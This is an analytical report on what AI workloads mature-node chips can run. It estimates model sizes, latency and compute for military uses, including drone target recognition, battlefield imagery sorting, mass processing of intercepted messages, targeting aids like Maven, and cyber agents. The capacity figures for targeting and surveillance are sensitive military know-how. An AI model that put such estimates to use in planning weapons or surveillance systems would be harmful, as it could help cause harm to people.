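# Which AI inference and fine-tuning workloads older-generation chips can handle, and what this means for limits on training compute

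## Older chips, and the difference between making a model and using one

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Companies train the largest artificial-intelligence (AI) models on processors from the newest nodes, 7 nm and below, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of such processors to China. Factories in many countries make chips at 28 nm and above for cars, radios, medical devices and aircraft, and export controls mostly don't apply to these chips. If a state had only chips made at 12 to 28 nm, what useful AI could it still run?

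Building a frontier AI model takes enormous processing power, but running a finished one takes far less, and a state can get a finished model without building it. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, lists weapons design, autonomous weapons and military decision-making among the uses of large AI models. It calls advanced chips "necessary for the development of these capabilities", which suggests that older chips can contribute very little, but the claim is about development.

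### Process nodes, and what an older one costs

*Section 301 and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines a process node as a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques that determine the characteristics of a chip's transistors, the microscopic switches that do its computing. The nanometre figure in a node's name used to match a physical dimension but no longer does. *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* (Gao, Yockey and Chertouh, 2025) notes that the gates of neighbouring transistors are 90 nm apart on Intel's 22 nm process, and the dimensions differ on other firms' processes.

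A chip design is specific to one process node. Engineers create it with a kit that the factory supplies for a particular process, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A state that obtained the design of a 4 nm processor would have to redesign the chip before a 28 nm plant could make it, and the result would be bigger or weaker.

How much bigger or weaker an older chip is depends on how densely its transistors are packed. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chips became millions of times faster and more efficient over that period, according to CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* summarises an example from the same report. Nvidia's Tesla P100, a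 16 nm graphics processor, has 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. A hypothetical 5 nm chip of the same area would have 90.7 billion, six times as many. A state limited to 16 nm therefore needs about six large chips to match the transistor count of one 5 nm chip. It also has to wire them together, and moving data between them takes extra time and power.

Newer transistors also take less energy to switch. AI engineers count work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Nvidia rates its 12 nm V100 at 300 watts and 125 trillion FLOP/s, and its H100, made on a 4 nm-class process, at 700 watts and 989 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 therefore does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per watt, partly because of the newer process and partly because of better chip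 design.

Fetching data from memory also uses energy, and the node matters less here. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) cite figures for a process of about 45 nm, where fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and a floating-point operation on the chip takes a few. They add that shrinking the logic has not narrowed that gap in proportion.

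### Which chips count as mature

In trade policy, a "mature" or "legacy" chip is usually one made at 28 nm or an older node. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Legacy semiconductor* definition covers logic chips of the 28 nm generation or older and excludes any with fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs). Chipmakers generally moved from planar transistors to FinFETs at around 16 nm, so a 12 nm chip is not legacy under this definition, however old it is. The boundary is a convention. The Congressional Research Service gives it as "22nm or 28nm and larger" and notes that Chinese policy treats 28 nm as advanced. A draft treaty, discussed later with the limits of training-compute agreements, also draws a line at 28 nm.

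"Mature-node" is used more broadly here, to mean any chip whose logic is made on a 12 nm or older process, including the 14 and 16 nm generations. Grouping these makes sense because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, developed its 12 nm process as a refinement of its 16 nm one. A state under export controls could also plausibly end up relying on chips in this wider range. American controls on chipmaking equipment use a 16 nm threshold, according to a summary of the October 2023 rules on the legal news site Mondaq, and Gao and colleagues write that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can already produce 14 nm chips with machines it bought under looser rules.

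7 nm is not a mature node under either convention, so Huawei's Ascend AI processors, which SMIC makes on a 7 nm-class process, are not evidence of what mature nodes can do.

Regulators keep using the node partly because they can check it. A factory knows which node it is using, but a customer can misstate how fast a chip will be, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) observed that the factory may struggle to find out the true speed. However, the node is a rougher guide to a chip's usefulness. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) describes a second measure, "performance density", which divides processing performance by silicon area, counting only logic dies with non-planar transistors.

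Supply at the older nodes is ample. According to the Congressional Research Service, mature-node chips, in the trade-policy sense, made up 88% of chips sold worldwide in 2023 and 40% of their value. China produced about a third of them in 2024. The US government has treated this as a trade problem more than a military one. Connatser, in *US won't restrict exports of 'mature chips' to China*, reported that a senior export-control official said the government had no interest in extending its restrictions to these chips. A later investigation found that the US could impose tariffs in response to China's chip policies, but in December 2025 the US Trade Representative proposed a rate of 0% until June 2027.

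### Making a model and using one

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A town housing office, for example, might want a model to draft replies to tenants' letters.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model, a developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well. By a common rule of thumb, this takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, Patel and Singh get 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. One V100 running at its rated peak would need about 180 years to do that much computation.

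The office might then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it picks up a task or a style. With 5,000 old letters and replies of 1,000 tokens each, the same rule gives 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for one pass, or about half an hour of the V100's peak arithmetic. (Memory makes the real job harder than that, for reasons that belong with fine-tuning.)

Using the finished model is called inference, and it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Reading a 700-token letter and writing a 300-token reply takes 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, or an eighth of a second at the V100's peak speed. By this arithmetic, the compute used for pre-training would be enough to answer about 45 billion such letters.

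Inference has two stages with different bottlenecks. In *prefill*, the model reads all 700 tokens of the tenant's letter at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for hundreds of tokens, so the limit is how fast it can calculate. In *decode*, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. So decode is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. The housing office's reply therefore takes well over an eighth of a second.

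Pre-training requires fast links between chips and reliable hardware as well as raw arithmetic, which is the other reason older chips do badly at it. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for inference, but would not recommend it for training. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange their corrections to the parameters, and the V100's links carry a third as much data as the H100's. A run also lasts weeks or months, and one failed device can force the operators back to an earlier saved copy of the model. The researchers inferred these problems from the hardware and did not attempt a training run.

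Older chips are poor at training, but they can still train large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. GPT-4, a 2023 model, took around 10²⁵ FLOP to train by public estimates, which is about 2,500 V100-years at peak. At a quarter of peak, a more realistic rate, 40,000 V100s would take three months. A large state could probably do this, although the run would be expensive and fragile, and the model would be years behind the frontier.

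### Four tests of adequacy

Whether an older chip is good enough for a job depends on the job. The chapters that follow use four tests.

1. **The model has to fit in memory.** At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB, which is all the memory on the smaller version of the V100, and the KV cache needs another half a gigabyte for a text of 4,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB: nine V100s for the parameters alone, or two H100s.
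2. **It has to answer fast enough for the use.** The housing office can wait a minute for a draft. Someone reading along in a chat wants perhaps five or six tokens a second. A drone that steers by camera needs its answer within a fraction of a second, and a better answer later is worthless.
3. **Each output has to be affordable.** Both hardware and electricity count here. Cao and colleagues put a cluster like theirs at about $22,000 in March 2026 prices, against $600,000 for a system with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. But these are prices for cards that data centres are throwing out, and they are little guide to what a state would pay to manufacture its own.
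4. **The total volume has to suffice.** Two hundred letters a day is a trivial load, and every intercepted message in a war is not. Counting FLOP/s is a bad way to estimate this capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

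Adding chips will nearly always make up for a shortfall in total output, but it may do little to speed up a single reply, because the reply's tokens still have to be generated one after another.

### The reference chips

The table gives the hardware specifications that Cao and colleagues list for four generations of Nvidia processor. These are not measurements, and real programs run slower than the peak speeds.

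| Chip | Process node | Silicon area | Memory | Peak arithmetic (16-bit) | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 16 GB | 125 TFLOP/s | 900 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 80 GB | 312 TFLOP/s | 1,555 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H100 | 4 nm class | 815 mm² | 80 GB | 989 TFLOP/s | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | 4 nm class | 1,600 mm² | 192 GB | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 8,000 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

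(1 TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. The A100's bandwidth appears to belong to the 40 GB version of the card; the 80 GB version is faster.)

On the same area of silicon, the H100 does arithmetic nearly eight times as fast as the V100 but reads memory less than four times as fast. The difference in memory speed matters more for decode.

The V100 is the main test case because it is a 12 nm chip on which people have run modern language models and published the results. Cao and colleagues ran their cluster for a year and tested it with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family.

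Their results show that the V100 uses far more energy per token than the B200. On long inputs with short answers, they put the V100's carbon emissions per token at about 4 times the B200's for the small model and over 40 times for the large one. On short inputs with long answers, their tables give about 43 times and 16 times. These are close to energy ratios, because nearly all of the V100's emissions come from electricity and the comparison assumes the same grid for every chip. The ratios may be too low. The tables imply that each V100 draws about 72 watts whatever the workload, against about 500 for each H100. Since the V100 is rated at 300 watts, the tables seem to divide one card's power among four cards. If so, the true ratios are about four times higher.

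The V100 is a favourable stand-in for mature chips in general. Its die is close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece, and it uses stacked, high-bandwidth memory that a state with only mature-node logic might be unable to make or buy. The United States has controlled exports of some kinds of this memory since December 2024. A 28 nm graphics processor would do worse. But the V100 dates from 2017 and lacks fast support for the compact number formats that newer chips use, which a new 12 nm design could add. Chips designed for inference at 14 and 28 nm go further in that direction.

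## What armed forces use AI for, and how much computing each use takes

Three of the four tests depend on the job as much as on the chip, because military uses of AI differ widely in model size, deadline and daily volume. An image detector on a drone may have ten million parameters and need to respond within a tenth of a second. A planning assistant may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but the staff officer using it can wait a minute.

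Armed forces publish little about the AI they run, so the evidence comes from wreckage, officials' speeches, procurement notices, research papers and company marketing. A processor found in a crashed drone was certainly in use, but a procurement notice shows only that somebody wanted one. Much of what outsiders know about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from such notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The requests don't show whether any of the resulting systems entered service.

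### Recognising targets on board drones and missiles

Ukrainian military intelligence has taken apart several Russian weapons and found small AI computers inside. The V2U, an attack drone flown near the city of Sumy, carries a Chinese-built minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor and selects targets by image recognition, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The processor module costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Khrystoforov's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reported a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reported a Jetson computer in the Monokhrom, an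 air-launched cruise missile, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identified it as an Orin.

Samsung makes the Jetson Orin on an 8 nm process, so none of these three weapons is an example of AI running on a mature-node chip. An older Russian drone, the Lancet-3, comes closer. The Institute for Science and International Security found numerous Western parts in recovered Lancets. According to published teardowns, the drone's image processor is Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a 16 nm module from 2017.

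These accounts come from one side in a war. Photographs of a circuit board are good evidence of the hardware but much weaker evidence of how independently the drone operates. Some hardware identifications are less certain. TechRadar notes that no independent laboratory has confirmed which chip is in the Molniya, another Russian drone suspected of using an Orin.

It is also unclear how much of the Orin's speed the job needs. YOLOv8, a widely used family of image detectors that anyone can download, gives a sense of scale, though there is no particular reason to think that Russia uses it. Its five versions have between 3 million and 68 million parameters, so even the largest takes up less than 0.2 GB. The second-smallest needs about 29 billion FLOP to examine a 640-by-640-pixel image, which comes to 0.86 TFLOP/s at 30 images a second.

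The TX2's peak is about 1.3 TFLOP/s, and real programs usually run well below the peak, so the older module would probably struggle to keep up. It could instead run the smallest version of the detector, which needs 0.26 TFLOP/s at the same rate, or keep the larger version and process only ten images a second. For a drone flying at 50 metres a second, that is one image every five metres. A 16 nm module can therefore do basic target recognition, but with a less accurate detector or fewer images of the target. A newer chip allows larger detectors and more cameras within the same weight and battery power.

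Some Chinese military researchers want to put language models on drones as well. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes papers arguing that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are small enough for this. Experts at a PLA artillery academy, however, consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They suggest the "more compact" V3, though they say it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

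The suggestion doesn't work, because R1 and V3 are the same size, with 671 billion parameters each. Even at 4 bits per parameter, either model would take up about 336 GB, and the largest Jetson Orin has 64 GB of memory. DeepSeek has also released much smaller models, and one of those could fit on a drone, but claims about what R1 can do would not apply to them.

A ground vehicle can carry a bigger computer. In February 2025 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can do combat-support work autonomously at 50 km/h. TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". That claim rests on an announcement, which doesn't specify which tasks the language model does. Small vision models are a more plausible choice for steering at that speed.

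### Sorting imagery

The best-documented military AI system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. In March 2026, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had ordered Maven to become a program of record by the end of that September, which would give it a settled place in the defence budget.

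Maven contains at least two kinds of model, and they need very different amounts of computing. According to Vision of Humanity, machine-learning models classify objects in incoming data and attach a confidence score to each detection. It also says officers use Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to put intelligence reports into plain language. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that users question Maven in ordinary English through Claude.

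The Pentagon has published little about the hardware behind Maven's detectors, but the computing they need can be estimated. At half a metre per pixel, images of the whole of Iran divide into about 16 million squares of 640 by 640 pixels. The largest YOLOv8 model would need around 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process them all, which would take one V100 about nine hours at peak speed. A real system would use several sensors and overlapping images, and would repeat the search every day. This could multiply the work by ten or a hundred, which is still a modest amount of computing for a state.

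Live video takes more computing. Running the same model on one feed of 30 images a second takes 7.7 TFLOP/s, so a thousand feeds would take 7,700 TFLOP/s, more than the peak output of 60 V100s. An operator who can accept three images a second would cut this by nine-tenths.

Sources disagree about how much the language model, Claude, adds to Maven. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven itself matters more to American targeting than Claude, which commentators have wrongly treated as the main driver. Klare gives Claude a larger role and writes that, since it was added in late 2024, commanders have been able to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a strike. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in Iran with precise coordinates.

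The Pentagon's behaviour is some evidence for Forecast International's view. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. Planning that swap would be hard if the whole system depended on one language model. But OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* suggests that the Pentagon could find Claude difficult to give up. Replacing one frontier model with another also doesn't show that a much weaker model would be good enough.

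In either case the volume is small. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the language model read and wrote 20,000 tokens for each target, which is a generous guess, it would process 20 million tokens on the busiest day, or about 230 a second. If officers considered ten candidates for every target they struck, the rate would be about 2,300 a second.

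Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, so their attention may be a tighter limit than computing. On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary American assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played a role, but a larger model or faster chip using the same maps would not have corrected them.

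China is seeking many of the same functions. The requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed include software to recognise ships and vehicles in satellite images, identify submarines from sonar recordings, and combine data from several kinds of sensor. One was for cameras that could track at least 350 vehicles at once. Modestly sized vision models can handle most of these tasks, although combining sensor data across many platforms is also a hard communications problem.

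### Intercepts, transcription and document search

Volume matters much more for intercepted messages. Suppose an intelligence service collects a million messages a day, averaging 500 tokens each. (These are round numbers for illustration.) That makes 500 million tokens a day, or an average of about 5,800 per second.

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, reading everything takes about 93 TFLOP/s with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 810 TFLOP/s with a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's requirement is within the peak of one V100. But chips fall well short of their peaks and messages don't arrive evenly, so the service would need considerably more hardware than these figures imply. How much more depends on the chips and the length of the texts, which a later chapter covers.

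The computing needed also depends on how much the model writes. If it only labels each message "relevant" or "irrelevant", nearly all the work is prefill. Writing a 100-token summary of every message would take 100 million tokens a day, or nearly 1,200 a second. That is decode work, so memory bandwidth would matter more than arithmetic speed.

The service can use much less computing power by sorting the messages in two stages. If the 8-billion-parameter model first discards 95% of them, the 70-billion-parameter model has to process only 50,000 a day, or about 290 tokens a second. The two models together then need about 130 TFLOP/s, a sixth of what the large model would need to process every message. However, the small model will discard some messages that the large one would have flagged.

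Many intercepts are speech, which software must first turn into text. In conversation, 500 tokens take about two and a half minutes to say, so a million such recordings a day would contain about 42,000 hours of audio. The largest version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI lets anyone download, has about 1.5 billion parameters. Based on its published dimensions, it needs roughly 2.7 trillion FLOP to transcribe half a minute of audio. Transcribing all the recordings as they arrive would therefore take about 160 TFLOP/s, more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the transcripts.

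PLA units have repeatedly asked for tools of this kind. Probasco and colleagues found requests for "rapid intelligent translation" of Ukrainian texts and for live translation of English-language video, and one for more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a unit sought a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA had adapted Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others for intelligence work, along with foreign models from Meta and OpenAI.

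One publicly known adaptation is ChatBIT, a question-answering model for military intelligence described in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Six researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. (The journalists call the base model Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama, which also came in that size.) The model takes up 26 GB at 16 bits per parameter and needs two of the smaller V100s, but at 4 bits it fits easily on one.

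The researchers reported that ChatBIT did better than some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had used only 100,000 military dialogues, while most models are trained on trillions of tokens.

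That comparison is partly unfair because fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pre-training. Her doubt about the results is still reasonable, since 100,000 dialogues can teach a model a style and some vocabulary but can't improve its reasoning much. ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that the PLA's researchers can adapt a foreign model cheaply, though it does little to show that the result was useful.

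Searching an archive takes even less computing than translating it. A typical system runs a small model once on each document to build an index. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the few most relevant passages and gives only those to the language model. Analysts want answers within seconds, but a few thousand of them ask far fewer questions in a day than an interception service collects messages.

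### Staff work and planning aids

The US military now uses commercial language models for office work on a large scale. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal AI site, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. Citing the official notice, Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT is for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) gives filling out travel forms as an example. The ChatGPT model available at launch was GPT-5.4 Terra. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the parameter counts of these models.

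The site has 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026), but it is less clear how much they use it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) repeats an earlier Pentagon count of 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means 50 million prompts, the average user sent fewer than two a week. Some users had joined partway through, but that average is still hard to reconcile with daily use.

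At 2,000 tokens for each prompt and its reply, 50 million prompts over five months come to about 670 million tokens a day, only a third more than in the intercept example. If 1.5 million people each sent ten prompts a day, the total would be 30 billion tokens a day, or an average of 350,000 a second, with most arriving during working hours. The same count includes hundreds of thousands of software agents, which could add far more.

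In China, DataExa sells a military language model called Tianji. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* lists versions with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters. The largest appears to need six of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors with 64 GB of memory each. That is plausible, since 130 billion parameters take up 260 GB at 16 bits and the six chips have 384 GB in total. However, recent Ascends are not mature-node chips.

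China: Technosphere reports that a PLA regional command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport, and that a command academy asks it questions such as how a certain tank performs at high altitude. Another centre supposedly used it to cut the total time for threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. These accounts seem to come largely from the vendor. The eight seconds can't include the strike, and even at 20 tokens a second a language model could write only 160 tokens in that time. If the figure is right, conventional software probably does much of the processing.

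DeepSeek's models appear in a growing number of Chinese military procurement documents. Cheung and Lau found dozens over six months in 2025 that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. This is a small share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, although classified purchases would not appear there. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

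Reuters, examining the same trend, found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips, but it could not verify all of Cheung and Lau's tenders, according to BusinessWorld. How far China has deployed these systems is a state secret, as OODA Loop notes. There is therefore strong evidence of widespread Chinese interest in language models, but little evidence so far of widespread operational use.

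### Cyber operations

Cyber work involves two very different computing loads. One is monitoring, in which software checks a stream of network records for signs of an intruder. The models can be small, but the records arrive continuously and a warning is most useful within seconds. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for collecting and analysing network data, but few of the requests for routine network security explicitly mentioned an AI technique.

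The other is to have a language model write and examine code, or act as an agent. In March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province issued a notice seeking a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". McFaul and Bresnick, who describe the notice, treat it as a sign that the PLA is exploring such uses. They add that public documents reveal little about its actual offensive capabilities.

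The speed of a single reply becomes important again for an agent, because each step depends on the one before. An agent that takes 200 steps and writes 500 tokens at each must produce 100,000 tokens in sequence. At six tokens a second, which is fast enough for a chat, this takes more than four and a half hours. At 100 tokens a second, it takes 17 minutes. The agent's growing history also takes up more and more memory. Of the military uses, cyber operations are also the most likely to need a better model than an older or smaller one, an issue covered under existing, copied and stolen models.

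### Weapons and AI research

Military researchers can wait longer for results than any other users in the armed forces, but their jobs need more computing. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear on radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick report that the laboratory wanted to use two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The first is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs.

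At 16 bits per parameter, the two models together take 204 GB, which would fit on three H100s. The laboratory asked for more than five times as many, so it may have planned to fine-tune the models, serve many users or run simulations alongside them. The request shows what the laboratory hoped to get, which may be well above what the work needs.

Other requests are less demanding. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide "NVIDIA V100 or A100" processors. At least one military customer was therefore willing to use the V100, a 12 nm chip. This may have been an easy choice, because conventional physics simulations often need double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number. The V100 does this at almost 8 TFLOP/s, compared with about 1 TFLOP/s for the H20, a much newer chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

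Aircraft designers also use language models as assistants. Cheung and Lau cite a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters, as saying in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Answering questions from a few hundred engineers takes little computing power. Pomfret and Pang describe a more experimental use, in which two researchers from the institute's parent company, AVIC, used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming.

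AI research is the exception, because developing a new model means training many trial versions before the final run, and older chips do this badly. An armed force with only older chips would have to depend mainly on models others have made.

Model sizes and volumes in the table are estimates based on the examples above unless a case is named. "In use" means that wreckage or a public statement by an official or user supports the claim.

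| Use | Model size (parameters) | Response time | Volume | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on drones and missiles | 3–70 million | About 0.1 seconds or less | 10–30 images a second per weapon | In use: V2U, Shahed and Monokhrom, all with 8 nm processors |
| Sorting imagery | Tens to hundreds of millions | Seconds for video, hours for satellite surveys | Up to thousands of video feeds | In use: Maven. Tendered: PLA requests |
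| Targeting aids | Unpublished for Claude | Seconds to minutes | About 20 million tokens a day for 1,000 targets | In use: Claude within Maven |
| Sorting intercepted text | 8–70 billion | Minutes to hours | 500 million tokens a day for a million messages | Tendered: PLA requests for text analysis |
| Transcription and translation | 1.5 billion for speech, more for translation | Seconds if live, otherwise hours | 42,000 hours of audio a day for a million recordings | Tendered: PLA requests |
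| Document search and questions | 13–70 billion | Seconds | Low: thousands of analysts | Studied: ChatBIT |
| Staff writing and planning | 7 billion to several hundred billion | Seconds to a minute | 0.7–30 billion tokens a day at American scale | In use: GenAI.mil. Vendor claims: Tianji. Tendered: DeepSeek tools |
| Cyber operations | Small for monitoring, large for agents | Seconds for warnings, minutes to hours for agents | Continuous network records; 100,000 or more written tokens per agent task | Tendered: PLA cyber range |
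| Weapons and AI research | 32–70 billion in one request, plus simulations and training | Hours to weeks | Few users, large jobs | In use: DeepSeek at an aircraft institute. Tendered: H100s, H20s, and V100s or A100s |

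## Why writing text depends more on memory than on the process node

Decode requires rereading the model for every token, so memory bandwidth is a better guide than arithmetic speed to how much faster the H100 generates text than the V100. The H100 has eight times the V100's arithmetic speed but less than four times its memory bandwidth, and for a single user the actual speedup is usually smaller than the bandwidth ratio.

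### Two limits on speed

In each step, a chip has arithmetic to do and data to read. It can do both at once, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

> time per step ≥ the larger of (FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per second) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model. It gives the best possible time, and real programs take longer.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the arithmetic and the memory reads are both easy to estimate. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Each step also reads the whole model once from off-chip memory, because on-chip memory is far too small to hold it.

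Suppose the housing office runs Llama 3 8B on the 32 GB version of the V100. In prefill, the chip processes all 700 tokens of a tenant's letter in one step. The arithmetic takes 90 milliseconds at peak speed and reading the model's 16 GB takes 18, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode, each new token needs only 0.13 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the chip still has to read all 16 GB, which takes 18 milliseconds. The 300-token reply therefore takes at least 5.3 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time.

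An H100 could read the letter in 11 milliseconds and write the reply in 1.4 seconds. It is 7.9 times as fast as the older chip at reading but only 3.7 times as fast at writing, which takes up nearly all the time on both chips.

Measurements show the same contrast between the two stages. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four language models on the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100 with faster memory. During prefill, the main matrix multiplications in the dense models kept the chip's processing units 73% to 97% busy. During decode, with one to eight requests at a time, the figure was 6.5% to 12.7%.

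Even the decode figure overstates how much useful work the chip does. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each request supplies only one row per step. With eight requests, seven-eighths of every block is empty, but the chip's counters still record the empty rows as work.

### Sharing each read among several users

If several people are waiting for replies, the chip can process their requests together as a batch, reading each parameter once and using it for every reply. The arithmetic grows with the number of users in the batch, while the time to read the parameters stays the same. Extra users therefore add almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

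That happens at the chip's balance point, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. From the specifications in the first chapter, this is 139 FLOP per byte for the V100, 295 for the H100 and 281 for the B200. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two FLOP per user, so the balance point is also the number of users a chip can write for in the time it takes to write for one, if there is room in memory for all their texts. For the V100, that is 139 users. With 8-bit parameters the number halves, because the chip reads half as many bytes for the same arithmetic.

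The table applies these limits to Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. The figures are upper bounds because they leave out the KV cache and assume peak speeds.

| Users in the batch | V100: total tokens a second | V100: arithmetic used | H100: total tokens a second | H100: arithmetic used | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.7% | 209 | 0.3% | 3.7 times |
| 32 | 1,800 | 23% | 6,700 | 11% | 3.7 times |
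| 139 | 7,800 | 100% | 29,100 | 47% | 3.7 times |
| 295 | 7,800 | 100% | 61,800 | 100% | 7.9 times |

At the same small or medium batch size, the V100 leaves a smaller share of its computing capacity idle than the H100. The H100 gets its full eightfold advantage over the V100 only when it serves about 300 people at once. A state with old chips is therefore at less of a disadvantage when it serves a few dozen analysts than when it runs a service for a million users.

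Memory capacity may stop the V100 from reaching its balance point. Each user needs a separate KV cache, and a 32 GB card has about 16 GB left after loading this model. That is enough for around 120 users with 1,000 tokens each, but only 30 with 4,000 tokens each. The chip also has to read all those caches at every step, which slows generation considerably when documents are long.

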